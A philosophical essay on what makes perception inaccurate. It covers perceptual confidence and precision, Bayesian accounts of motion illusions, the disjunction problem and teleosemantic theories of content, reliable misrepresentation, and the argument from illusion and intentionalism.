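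The remaining reply is that accuracy comes in degrees and that philosophers should stop asking for a sharp line. Morrison (2016) accepts this in *Perceptual Confidence* and concludes, more radically, that there is often no objective fact about which of two experiences is more accurate. Suppose a ball is 6 metres away. One experience assigns 20, 38 and 42 per cent confidence to distances of 6, 7 and 8 metres and none to 9, and another assigns 25 per cent to each of the four. Morrison scores them by giving full weight to the confidence at the true distance and less weight to the confidence at the others. If the weights for 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the even spread scores higher, at 35.6 against 34.2. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, it scores lower, at 52.1 against 53. Morrison gives the two results the other way round, apparently by a slip, but the ranking does reverse,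 and he sees no principled way to choose between the weightings.

He also infers that the distinction between veridical and illusory experience is superficial. If any confidence in a distance other than the real one made an experience illusory, most peripheral vision would be illusory. But if an experience were veridical whenever it included some confidence in the real distance, then one that favoured the wrong person could count as correctly seeing the right one. Any line drawn between these extremes would be a matter of convention.

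Morrison's relativism is right about some pairs of experiences, such as A and B, but not about all of them. If two bell curves have the same spread, the one centred nearer the truth does better on every measure in the table. Someone whose estimate moves from 108 mm to 103 mm with no change in spread has therefore become more accurate. Morrison himself allows that an experience which assigns full confidence to the real distance is completely accurate. So we can say that the misperception of a length grows as the centre of the estimate moves away from the truth, and leave it partly to convention how far away it must be to count as an illusion.

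### Whether experience assigns confidence

All this assumes that a perceptual state has a spread. Morrison thinks that conscious experiences do, and that the spread consists of degrees of confidence. In his main example, a man walks towards a viewer from far away. At first he looks as though he could be Isaac, then as though he probably is, and finally just like Isaac. These degrees needn't match the viewer's beliefs. She may know that Isaac is out of town, yet the man may still look to her as though he could be Isaac.

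Suppose that someone trusts her experience completely and ends up 55 per cent confident that the man is Isaac. If her experience represented him as Isaac, trusting it should have made her certain. Morrison thinks the simplest explanation is that the experience itself assigned 55 per cent. He argues similarly against the view that experience represents only a range of values. When people see an oval out of the corner of their eye, their confidence peaks at one elongation and trails off on either side. If their experience represented only a range of elongations, trusting it would make them equally confident in all of them.

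Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, replies that confidence is always confidence in an answer to some question. A diner in a candlelit room may be very confident that the tablecloth is red and not blue, but unsure whether it is scarlet or crimson, even though her experience is the same for both questions. To have a degree of confidence, she needs a perceptual representation, a question about it, a set of possible answers, and a probability for each answer. Denison also cites experiments in which people who made a fast perceptual decision needed more time to report their confidence in it. In other experiments, training people to change their own brain activity changed their confidence reports but not their accuracy.

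She would describe the uncertainty of experience by its precision, meaning how well the perceiver can tell apart nearby values of a feature. The line example supports her view for continuous magnitudes. State A has no single degree of confidence that the line is "about 100 mm", since it assigns a probability of 6 per cent to lengths within 2 mm of the true length and 69 per cent to lengths within 10 mm. Its degree of confidence depends on which interval is chosen, but A is more precise than B without any such choice.

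In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, Morrison answers that most of this disagreement is about words, but he finds two substantive points. One is whether perception sorts things into categories automatically, which would supply the possible answers without anyone asking a question. The other is about blur, where Denison points out that a crisp dot seen without glasses can look just like a smudge on the page, so the experience need not seem like a spread of possible positions for a dot. Morrison thinks that seeing a sharp image blurrily differs intrinsically from seeing a blurred image sharply.

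Block rejects both confidence and precision as accounts of how probabilities in the brain might appear in experience. He argues that the confidence in Isaac's case depends on categories that thought brings to perception, and that precision would lead one to expect blur. But a vertical grid in the centre of vision looks crisply vertical, even though the cells that respond to it also respond to tilted grids. He prefers a model in which groups of neurons compete and the winners determine what the person sees. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the whole distribution appears in experience, but less so for Morrison, who allows that an experience may assign full confidence when conditions are good. Morrison's own examples involve dim light, long distances and the edge of the visual field.

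Other philosophers also disagree about whether perceptual experiences have degrees of confidence. Jessie Munton defends visual confidence in *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification*, arguing that it explains how seeing can justify beliefs to different degrees. Vindrola and Raleigh (2020), in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, prefer the orthodox view that experiences have contents without degrees of confidence. Even Morrison, reviewing the scientific evidence in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, calls it "supportive but not decisive".

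Whether the *brain* represents probabilities is a separate question. Denison argued that it does in a collaboration between opponents. That collaboration (Rahnev, Block and colleagues 2021) found substantial disagreement even about what probabilistic perception is and how to test for it. One can consistently hold, as she seems to, that perceptual processing uses probabilities but experience does not feel probabilistic.

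Gross distinguishes putting probabilities in a perceptual state's content from putting them in its attitude, which is the way the state holds that content. Morrison considers the content "This experience assigns fifty per cent confidence that the ball is 8 metres from my head". That content would be true whenever someone had the experience, so an experience with no other content could never be an illusion. If the probability belongs to the attitude, the content is just that the ball is 8 metres away, which is true or false whatever the degree of confidence. The attitude view is therefore better for anyone who wants perceptual error to be a mismatch with the world.

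### Reasonable but inaccurate

A perceptual system can work well and still get a property wrong. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, built a model of how people estimate the velocity of moving patterns. Its only assumptions are that the initial measurements are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. Under these assumptions, the best estimate is often wrong, and its errors match a wide range of the mistakes people make.

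In a simplified one-dimensional version, suppose the velocities a system meets cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees of visual angle per second, and that a measurement has noise with standard deviation *n*. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is the measurement multiplied by 10² / (10² + *n*²). For a high-contrast pattern, *n* might be 2.5, and the estimate should be about 94 per cent of the measured speed. For a faint pattern, *n* might be 10, and the estimate should be half the measured speed. A pattern moving at 10 degrees per second will then look on average as if it is moving at about 9.4 when clear and 5 when faint.

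When *n* is 10, halving the measurements reduces their average squared error from 100 to 50 across all the velocities the system meets. A system that halves its measurements is systematically biased, but it is more accurate on average than one that uses the unbiased raw measurements, so bias alone is a poor guide to how well a perceptual system works.

In a comment published with the paper, Wilson Geisler and Daniel Kersten suggest that motion illusions researchers had attributed to an imprecise neural mechanism may be just what a rational perceptual system would produce. Their claim is about how the system uses its evidence, so a percept of the faint pattern as moving at 5 degrees per second is still wrong by 5, just as a well-supported belief can be false. The mistake can have practical consequences. Block mentions evidence that drivers go faster in poor light, as one would expect if they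 underestimated speed, though apparently not in fog.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks the success of these models is evidence that the brain contains the distributions they use. Block is unconvinced, because a theory of rational risk-taking also predicts how pea plants grow, and nobody supposes that pea plants represent probabilities. In the experiment he cites, researchers divided the roots of individual plants between a pot with steady nutrients and a pot with fluctuating ones. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful, and more in the fluctuating pot when nutrients were scarce.

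If human vision is like the pea plant in this respect, the standard deviations of A and B may appear only in a scientist's description of the perceiver. The logarithmic score would then evaluate that description, but the perceiver's estimate would still be 8 mm too long.

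## What makes a perceptual state wrong rather than about something else

Someone crossing a field on a dark night sees a cow that looks to her like a horse. She has made a mistake. But suppose that a perceptual state represents whatever causes it. Both horses and cows at night cause her state, so it represents that a horse or a cow at night is in front of her, which is true. Fodor, who gave this example, called the difficulty the disjunction problem because every apparent error adds another alternative to what the state represents.

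The Müller-Lyer illusion would not count as an error either. If equal lines with fins can cause the same state as unequal lines, the state would represent the lines as unequal *or* as equal with fins, and nobody who looked at the figure would be wrong about it. Limbeck-Lilienau (2013), in *Seeing, Blindness and Illusion*, points out that the problem is broader outside perception. A question about cats may make someone think of cats without any error, yet her thought isn't about "cats or questions about cats". In perception, representing a cat when no cat is there is always an error, so an account of what a perceptual state represents must also explain how that state can be wrong.

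Philosophers usually test their answers with the example of a frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, but the frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. A toad similarly treats a strip that moves lengthwise as prey, whether it is a worm or a piece of card, but not one that moves broadside on. A frog that snaps at a pellet may be misperceiving it or misjudging it, or it may represent nothing falsely and simply fail to catch food.

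### Information, learning and dependence

Correlation between a perceptual state and the world doesn't by itself determine whether the state is right or wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares two people, one of whom wears prisms that flip the image entering her eyes. She mistakenly reaches to the left for things on her right. But her visual states depend on the scene as systematically as the other person's do, and they carry just as much information about it.

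In 1981, Dretske tried to explain error in terms of information and learning. On his definition, a state carries the information that there is a horse only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of a horse is one. Information of this kind can't be false, so Dretske proposed that a state gets its content from the information it carries while someone is learning to use it. A child who learns *horse* from horses in daylight has a state that represents horses, and if a cow at night triggers it years later, the state is wrong.

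Fodor objected that nobody can say when the lessons end. He also pointed out that a cow at night would have triggered the child's state during the lessons if one had come along. On Dretske's account, the information a state carries depends on what would trigger it as well as on what did, so the child's state only carried the information that there was a horse or a cow at night. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, adds that a learner needs the right causal organisation before a learning period can give its states a function, so the learning period can't explain how representation begins. Appealing to a learning period also doesn't help much with the frog, whose response to prey is presumably innate.

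Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Since things can fail to perform their functions, a state can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a problem he then found with this proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if their magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, but not if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly.

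On Limbeck-Lilienau's reading of Dretske's theory, the frog's state has the content *fly*, so a frog that snaps at a pellet misperceives it as a fly. But if flies are the only small, dark, moving things around the pond, the state indicates small, dark, moving things as well as flies, and one could equally say that its function is to indicate the former. The frog would then have seen the pellet correctly. Dretske concluded in 1986 that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing has states with determinate content. On this view, if a frog can't do this, there is no fact about whether it has made a mistake.

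Graded states raise the disjunction problem in a less obvious form. In the simplified version of Weiss and colleagues' model of motion perception, a faint pattern moving at 10 degrees per second looks on average as if it is moving at 5. This estimate is wrong if it represents a speed of 5, but correct if it represents a faint pattern moving at 10. Among faint patterns, those moving at 10 are the most likely to produce the estimate, so a theory that identifies a state's content with the cause most likely to produce it implies that people perceive the pattern correctly. But slow movements are more common, and the faint patterns that produce an estimate of 5 are most often moving at about 5. People therefore misperceive the pattern according to a theory that identifies content with a state's most frequent cause, as Limbeck-Lilienau takes Robert Rupert's to do. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational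 Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent theories built only on statistical relations of this sort still don't fully solve the problem of error.

Fodor's own answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, relies on an asymmetry. Cows at night wouldn't cause horse-states if horses didn't, but horses could still cause them if cows never did. A state represents the cause that its other causes depend on in this way. So a horse-state caused by a cow still represents a horse, and the person in the field is wrong.

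This test favours *small, dark, moving thing* as the content of the frog's state. If flies became large and pale, they would no longer trigger the state, though pellets still would. Flies trigger it only because small, dark, moving things do, so a frog that snaps at a pellet does not misrepresent it.

Unfortunately, the same reasoning also applies to the pattern that small, dark, moving things cast on the frog's retina, since they trigger the state only by casting it. If someone covered the frog's eyes and projected the pattern onto its retina, the pattern would still trigger the state, but the things outside would not. Fodor adds that a state must be capable of having causes other than what it represents. Limbeck-Lilienau doubts that this excludes the retinal pattern, since a disturbance in the brain could produce the state without it. If he is right, the frog's state might represent only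 what is happening on its retina, and almost nothing short of a hallucination would make it inaccurate.

### What the state is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection preserved them because they pump. Pumping is therefore their function, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. Some also allow functions that come from learning (and perhaps, in artificial networks, from training). These theories differ on whose function determines content.

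Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories, starts with the systems that use a representation. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby, so a slap represents danger at that place and time. It can do so even if most slaps are false alarms, because an unnecessary dive harms a beaver much less than a missed predator does. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system uses its visual state to aim the tongue. Aiming this way fed ancestral frogs when there was food where the tongue went, so the state has the content *frog food there, now*. When a frog snaps at a pellet, it misperceives the pellet as food.

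Paul Pietroski thought that theories like Millikan's could assign the wrong content, and made up an animal called the kimu to show it. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, and thereby avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection preserves the mutation only because it keeps them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf and not the presence of red. Yet a kimu would run towards a red flag planted among snorf, and may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it, and notes that being nutritious, like the absence of snorf, is not a visible property.

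Karen Neander starts with the system that produces the state. Natural selection can't have favoured frogs' eyes for responding to nutritional value, because no frog's eye ever responded to it. It favoured them for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, so this is what the state represents. Neander answers the problem about the retina by arguing that the visual system evolved to respond to patterns of light *as a means* of responding to objects, not the other way round, so the state represents the object.

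On Neander's theory, the frog sees the pellet accurately. It would misjudge the pellet if it also believed the pellet was food, but a frog probably has no beliefs of that kind, in which case it has made no representational mistake. Frogs can still misperceive on this theory. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and its visual state then represents something large as small.

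Whether the toad counts as misperceiving the card depends on exactly how such a theory is worded. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts Neander's view, on which the state has the function of being *caused* by what it represents, with views on which it has the function of *varying along with* what it represents. Certain cells in the toad's brain fire in response to anything worm-shaped. Only the shape causes the firing, but in the toad's natural surroundings the firing also varies along with the presence of prey. Someone who holds a view of the second kind could therefore say that the toad misperceives the moving card as prey.

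Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental*, restricts her theory to low-level cognition that needs no concepts. Neander's supporters can appeal to scientific practice, since researchers explain the frog's behaviour by the size, darkness and movement of what it sees. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte uses this practice as a test and argues that Millikan's theory fails it.

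Nicholas Shea's theory combines functions with relations that a system can exploit. It applies to a system that produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. A history of selection, learning or survival must explain why the system produces this outcome, and its internal states must help produce it by correlating with things in the environment or by sharing their structure. If a plant closes its flowers only in response to temperature changes, its behavior isn't robust enough. A plant that also responds to light barely qualifies, and some critics think the theory is too generous in including it.

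A frog that catches flies at many distances and angles should easily qualify under Shea's theory. Selection preserved its snapping because snapping gets food, and the state's correlation with food at a certain place directly explains why it does. The state's correlation with small, dark things explains this only because such things are usually food. On Shea's theory, the state therefore seems to have a content close to the one Millikan assigns, and the frog that snaps at the pellet seems to misperceive it.

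Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't settle whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always go together, selection for detecting one is equally selection for detecting the other. Shapiro replies in *Darwin and Disjunction* that a trait counts as a solution to an evolutionary problem only under certain descriptions, and that biologists who study foraging rely on this. Withrington would require that what a perceptual state represents both helps to cause the state and benefits the system that uses it. Bergman would accept that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate, much as it is indeterminate how few hairs make a man bald.

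Bergman's view involves only a small concession, which makes it easier to accept. If a frog looks at a fly through a prism, it will snap to one side of the fly. On both Millikan's theory and Neander's, the frog's visual state represents something at a place where there is nothing, so the frog misperceives. The theories differ on what the frog represents as being there. An animal can therefore be clearly wrong about a place even if there is no good answer to whether it sees food. The same may well be true of errors about length and speed, where we often identify the same represented magnitude whether we look at a state's causes or its users.

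Donald Davidson imagined a Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself created by a chance collision of particles. Because Swampman has no evolutionary past, theories that base content on history imply that his states have no functions and no content, so he couldn't be wrong about the Müller-Lyer figure. Millikan and Neander answer that the intuition that he perceives things is false, just as the intuition that there could be water without H2O is false. David Papineau says that such a theory is about what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Others, such as Bence Nanay, define functions without reference to the past. Millikan and Neander's answer is consistent, but it means that nobody could tell whether a creature is ever mistaken just by examining its present state.

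### What a state represents and what it is applied to

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1996 that theories of this kind leave out the distinction between a representation's content and its *target*, which is what the representation is applied to on a given occasion. He holds that error is a mismatch between the two. A map of Boston isn't wrong in itself, but it leads to error when someone uses it to find their way around Chicago. Similarly, part of a chess program's memory may have the function of recording the current position. Whatever is stored there represents some arrangement of pieces, and the program is in error if that isn't the arrangement on the board.

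Limbeck-Lilienau defines the target as whatever causes the state on this occasion, and the content as what normally causes states of that type. This is simpler, but it works badly for hallucinations, whose actual cause may be a disturbance in the brain. The account would then wrongly imply that someone who hallucinates a cat is misrepresenting her own brain as a cat. It is better to say, with Cummins, that the target depends on the function the state is serving in the system.

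The distinction suits graded states because a mismatch can be large or small. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance in which the direction and length of one movement correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. Suppose the flowers are a kilometre from the hive. If the dance is off by one degree, the place it represents is about 17 metres from the flowers, and if it is off by ten degrees, about 174 metres. The target is the same in both cases, and the size of the error is the distance between the flowers and the place the dance represents. Calculating this distance requires a rule that matches every possible dance with a place. Millikan's theory already provides one, since on her view representations belong to systems whose members vary systematically with what they represent.

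This account also suits states that have no parts corresponding to a subject and a predicate. A belief that the upper line is longer contains a concept that picks out the line. A visual estimate of 108 mm may contain no such concept, but if the visual system is using it to estimate the upper line's length, that line is its target. The estimate is wrong if that line is 100 mm long, though it would have been right for a line of 108 mm.

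Still, the distinction between content and target doesn't tell us what determines a target. If functions do, we again have to ask whether the frog's visual system has the function of finding food or of finding small, dark, moving things. Cummins also needs content to be fixed independently of how the system uses the state, because otherwise content and target would never differ. He thought that a representation's own structure fixes its content, but the same structure can match many different things, as one contour map may fit two hills.

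### Being wrong in the same way every time

The theories above explain occasional errors by comparing them with cases in which things go well. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) asks what would happen if perception always got something wrong. Many philosophers and scientists have thought that nothing is really coloured, and that tomatoes merely reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. If this is true, every experience of a tomato as red is inaccurate in the same way. Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation and compares it to an aptitude test that gives the same people the same scores each time but doesn't measure aptitude.

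An error of this kind could be very useful. Someone who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park, whether or not it is red. If sugary foods always taste sweet to us and many poisons always taste bitter, we will eat the right things even if nothing is actually sweet or bitter. Survival in these cases depends on the same things producing the same perceptual states and different things producing different ones.

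Theories that tie content to what a state tracks, meaning roughly what it detects or correlates with, have trouble with perceptual states that are wrong but useful. On the view that nothing is coloured, our colour states are wrong but track the way surfaces reflect light. Our ancestors benefited from this tracking, so on a teleosemantic theory the states represent the way surfaces reflect light, and are accurate. The theory could allow the error if our ancestors had lived among coloured things that later lost their colours, but this is far-fetched, and selection would soon give the states a new content. Fodor's theory has a similar problem. For our colour states to represent colours, it requires that surfaces' power to cause those states depend on colours' power to do so. But if there are no colours, reflecting surfaces cause the states without them, so this dependence doesn't seem to hold.

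Mendelovici thinks the underlying problem is that all these theories require a false perception to have some other defect too, such as being useless or occurring in abnormal conditions. But a uniform error about colour needn't have any other defect.

Marc Artiga agrees that teleosemantics can't allow cases as tidy as this, but in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* he denies that this is a fault. On his view, a state represents the property that explains why selection favoured the mechanism behind it, and that property must have existed to explain this. He adds that teleosemantics can accommodate many regular errors. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle among large circles looks smaller than an equal circle among small ones. The mechanism that estimates size survived because it is usually right, and the illusion is a by-product.

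Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, agrees about the Ebbinghaus illusion but doesn't count it as a case of the kind she means, because the state that gives the wrong size for this circle gives the right size for others. She also thinks that Artiga's main reply makes it too easy to prove that colours exist. We would only have to establish that we represent colours and that doing so is useful, whereas normally we would work out what it takes for something to be coloured and then examine things to see whether they are.

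A tracking theorist can reply that working out what our colour states represent *is* part of that investigation. If they represent ways of reflecting light, then discovering that tomatoes reflect light in a certain way is discovering that they are red. Anyone who insists that the states represent something else needs another source of content, such as phenomenal character. Mendelovici's argument therefore can't refute tracking theories by itself. But a theorist who gives this reply concedes that tracking theories aren't neutral about colour, which is a real drawback for anyone who expected a theory of content to leave such questions open.

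Tracking theories can also allow some uniform errors by combining contents, though Mendelovici sets these cases aside. Her example of heaviness might be one of them. People seem to experience heaviness as a property of the object itself, although it depends on the Earth's pull, and this may be why some expect a heavy object to be just as hard to lift on the moon. If the experience combines *hard to lift* with *belonging to the object itself*, each part could have got its content by tracking something real, even though nothing has both properties. It is much less clear how to divide an experience of red in this way.

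For the perception of length, the objection applies to uniform errors but not to the Müller-Lyer illusion. On a tracking theory, it is impossible for everyone to see every line as 8 per cent longer than it is, because the state that 100 mm lines regularly produce represents 100 mm. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line produces a state that longer lines normally produce, while an equal line beside it does not. Tracking theories can count this as an error because they can compare the state with the perceiver's other responses to length.

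## How semantic and phenomenal accounts explain an illusion

A theory of content can explain how a visual state represents two equal lines as unequal without mentioning how the lines look to anyone. Many philosophers have thought that such an explanation leaves out the illusion itself. When a straight pencil looks bent in a glass of water, a bent shape seems to be in front of the viewer, and it is natural to ask what that shape is.

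### The argument from illusion

The answer to this question in the argument from illusion raises a problem for all perception. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applied to the pencil, is roughly as follows.

1. The pencil looks bent to the viewer, although it is straight.
2. Whenever something looks bent to someone, she is aware of something that really is bent.
3. The bent thing can't be the pencil, since the pencil is straight. So either the viewer is not aware of the pencil or she is aware of it only indirectly.
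4. From her own point of view, nothing about the experience marks it off from seeing a pencil that really is bent.
5. So there is no reason to think that she is directly aware of ordinary objects even when she sees them as they are.

The third step relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that two things are distinct if one has a property the other lacks. Philosophers have mostly disputed the second step. Howard Robinson, who defends sense-data, named it the Phenomenal Principle in 1994. In his version, if something appears to a person to have a "sensible" quality, such as colour or shape, then she is aware of something that has that quality. H.H. Price thought this was obvious. When a table looked brown to him, he wrote in 1932, it was "quite plain that I am acquainted with an actual instance of brownness".

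Without the restriction to sensible qualities, the principle would be false, since a man can look tired without anybody being aware of a tired thing. The principle's defenders have to explain why shape and colour are different.

So far the argument doesn't establish what the bent thing is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether it might be a physical object on the cornea or inside the eyeball, where people sometimes see things floating. But nobody has found objects there that match what people experience, so sense-datum theorists conclude that the bent thing is mental. Since accurate perception can seem just like illusion, they add that people are aware of sense-data in both cases.

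On the sense-datum theory, someone who looks at the Müller-Lyer figure is aware of two mental lines, one of which really is longer. This explains why the illusion survives measurement, since measuring the ink doesn't change the sense-data. But it doesn't explain why anybody is wrong about the ink. A bent coat hanger lying beside a straight pencil isn't a mistake about the pencil, and neither is a bent sense-datum, unless it represents the pencil or causes a false belief about it. Someone who has measured the lines has no false belief about their length, so in her case the sense-data would have to represent the lines. The theory therefore needs an account of content as well as sense-data.

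The inner object raises its own problems. Nothing in the brain turns yellow when someone looks at a yellow cup, so the yellow sense-datum apparently has to be non-physical. But it is hard to see how a non-physical object could cause that person to reach for the cup, or how one such object could be to the left of another. It is also unclear what it would be for one non-physical line to be longer than another.

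The waterfall illusion is a problem even for someone who accepts non-physical objects. If the rock looks both moving and not moving, the Phenomenal Principle requires an object that really is both, and no such object can exist. A sense-datum theorist could divide the appearance in two, as Mellor divided the content, but would then need two sense-data for a single rock.

Adverbialists think the argument begs the question, because only someone who already believes in sense-data would infer that something is bent from the fact that something looks bent. They explain the appearance by the *way* a person senses. Saying that David Beckham has a beautiful free kick means that he takes free kicks beautifully, not that he possesses an object called a free kick. Similarly, someone to whom a cup looks yellow senses "yellowly". This account avoids the inner object, but it also seems to leave the viewer's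 error unexplained. Sensing "bently" is a way of being affected, and it is no more accurate or inaccurate than limping is. An adverbialist who wants to say the viewer is wrong about the pencil has to explain what sensing in this way represents.

### The intentionalist reply

Intentionalists hold that the phenomenal character of a perceptual experience either is its representational content or depends entirely on it. In *Attention and Mental Paint*, Block (2010) lists Gilbert Harman, Michael Tye and Alex Byrne among the defenders of this view, and counts Elizabeth Anscombe's 1965 work as closely related.

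Semantic accounts reject the Phenomenal Principle, which means the argument from illusion fails at its second step. If a newspaper reports a warehouse fire that never happened, nobody concludes that something inside the newspaper is burning. In the same way, a visual state can represent a straight pencil as bent without anything in the viewer being bent. As Pautz explains in *Why Explain Visual Experience in Terms of Content?*, on this view nothing, not even a mental object, needs to have the apparent property.

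A defender of the principle might ask why the pencil looks bent, rather than some other shape, if the viewer isn't aware of anything that is actually bent. An intentionalist can answer that light from the pencil changes direction as it leaves the water, so it reaches the viewer's eye much as it would from a bent pencil in air. This puts her visual system in the state that bent things normally cause, and that state represents a bend.

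She might also object that reading about a fire is nothing like seeing one. Things people perceive seem present to them in a way that things they merely think about do not. In winter, people can think of a churchyard as it is in spring, but they can see it only as it is now. This is a good reason to distinguish perceiving from reading or believing, and intentionalists accept it. Pautz treats visual experience as an intentional state more basic than belief and introduces the term "sensorily entertaining" for it. The term doesn't explain what makes the state conscious, so intentionalists still have to explain why perceived things seem present. But the Phenomenal Principle doesn't obviously explain this either, because a pencil in a glass seems present in the illusion, while the sense-datum theorist says the viewer is directly aware of something else.

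Many intentionalists argue from introspection. When people try to attend to their experience of the pencil, they seem to find only the pencil and its apparent shape. Pautz thinks this argument fails and intentionalists should instead argue that their view best explains several features of experience. For example, experiences can be indeterminate and can depict impossible scenes. A line at the edge of vision may look longish without looking any exact length, just as a story can mention a man without giving his height. The content of the experience can leave the line's length open, but a sense-datum presumably has to have a particular length.

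Intentionalists disagree about which content makes an illusion inaccurate. Tye (2007), in *Intentionalism and the Argument from No Common Content*, imagines looking straight ahead into a mirror set at 45 degrees without realising it is there. The mirror reflects a white cube off to the right, which looks yellow because of special lighting. A cube that really is yellow sits behind the mirror, just where the reflected cube appears to be. If the experience represents only that there is a yellow cube ahead, it is accurate, even though the cube the viewer sees is white. If it represents *that* cube as yellow, it is inaccurate, even though there is a yellow cube ahead. Each verdict seems to leave something out, and Tye goes on to explore the idea that experiences have more than one content.

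### Three roles for phenomenal character

People sometimes treat at least three claims as one when they say that an illusion must involve "an inner appearance" or "what it is like" for the perceiver. These claims have different consequences for the error.

The first is the sense-datum theorist's claim that something inner really has the apparent property.

The second is that experience has felt qualities that go beyond its content. Block, borrowing a phrase from Harman, calls them mental paint. He has argued that two people might both see a tomato as red although it looks to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Their experiences would represent the same colour with different mental paint. The metaphor is slightly misleading, because real paint represents a red barn by being red, whereas Block denies that anything in a person's head is red or round when they see a red, round thing.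 He thinks mental paint may be a property of the nervous system.

Block accepts that experiences have contents that can be inaccurate, and says that false representation explains illusion better than the alternative he discusses, on which perception is a direct relation to the things perceived. He doesn't use mental paint to explain the error in an illusion. Someone could therefore accept both mental paint and the semantic account of error, but not the intentionalist's further claim that content determines how things look.

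The third claim is that phenomenal character itself fixes the accuracy condition. Terence Horgan and John Tienson call such content phenomenal intentionality. Mendelovici defends a similar view, which gives her the extra source of content she needs for reliable misrepresentation. On this view, any experience with the phenomenal character of seeing one line as longer represents one line as longer, without anything in the perceiver having to be longer, and it is inaccurate if the lines are equal.

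Pautz shows how close the third claim can come to intentionalism, since he identifies having an experience of a certain character with standing in a relation to a certain content. The disagreement with intentionalists such as Tye is about what explains what. In *Can Representationism Explain How Attention Affects Appearances?*, Watzl places Tye among those who hope to explain the content of experience in naturalistic terms, and Pautz among those who treat the notion of content as basic and think the content of an experience depends only on what is, roughly, inside the head.

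The two accounts differ over the case of two women whom Watzl calls Vert and Invert. A ripe tomato looks red to Vert but green to Invert, whose visual system is wired differently. Suppose that Invert's state responds to red things as reliably as Vert's does and guides her behaviour just as well. If content depends on what a state tracks, both women represent the tomato as red, and neither is wrong. If content depends on phenomenal character, Invert represents the tomato as green, so if it is red, she misperceives it every time. The phenomenal account also implies that Davidson's Swampman, if he had experiences like ours, would misperceive the Müller-Lyer figure from the moment he came into existence, whatever his history.

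Some people will think these verdicts are right, but the verdicts alone don't establish the third claim. Not every feeling has an obvious accuracy condition. Watzl mentions nausea, which one might think is neither accurate nor inaccurate. If that is right, phenomenal character doesn't always fix an accuracy condition, and defenders of the claim should explain why the look of a line fixes one when the feeling of nausea doesn't. They could plausibly answer that the look of a line already presents a line as having a certain length, but that is close to what they need to explain.

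### Attention and apparent contrast

Block's most direct evidence for mental paint comes from experiments on attention. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested whether attending to something changes how it looks, using two small striped patches on a grey screen and varying their contrast. At 22 per cent contrast, the light stripes are at most about 22 per cent brighter than the background and the dark stripes about 22 per cent darker.

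Observers kept their eyes on a point in the middle of the screen. After half a second, a black dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, either at that point or just above where one of the patches was about to appear. A sudden dot to one side draws attention there even if the observer doesn't want it to. After another 53 milliseconds, two patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side, each with stripes tilted left or right. The time from the start of the dot to the end of the patches was 160 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. The observers then pressed a key to report the tilt of whichever patch looked higher in contrast. This made tilt seem to be the point of the task, although the experimenters were interested in contrast. They also told the observers that the dot did not indicate which patch had higher contrast.

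Each of the two main experiments had sixteen participants, who each completed 2,000 trials after some practice. In one experiment, one patch always had 6 per cent contrast and the other varied from 2.5 to 16 per cent. In the second, the fixed patch had 22 per cent contrast and the varying patch ranged from 6 to 79 per cent. When the dot appeared in the middle, patches of equal contrast looked equal. When it appeared on one side, the patch on that side looked higher in contrast than it was. The results below are for the finer of the two stripe patterns.

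| Actual contrast of the attended patch | Contrast it appeared to have |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6% |
| 6% | 8.5% |
| 16% | 22% |
| 22% | 28% |

The observers might simply have favoured the side where the dot appeared. To test this, Carrasco and colleagues delayed the patches until half a second after the dot, when its automatic pull on attention had worn off, and the effect disappeared. In another test, they asked which patch looked *lower* in contrast. A bias towards the dot would still have made observers choose the patch beside it more often, but they chose it less often.

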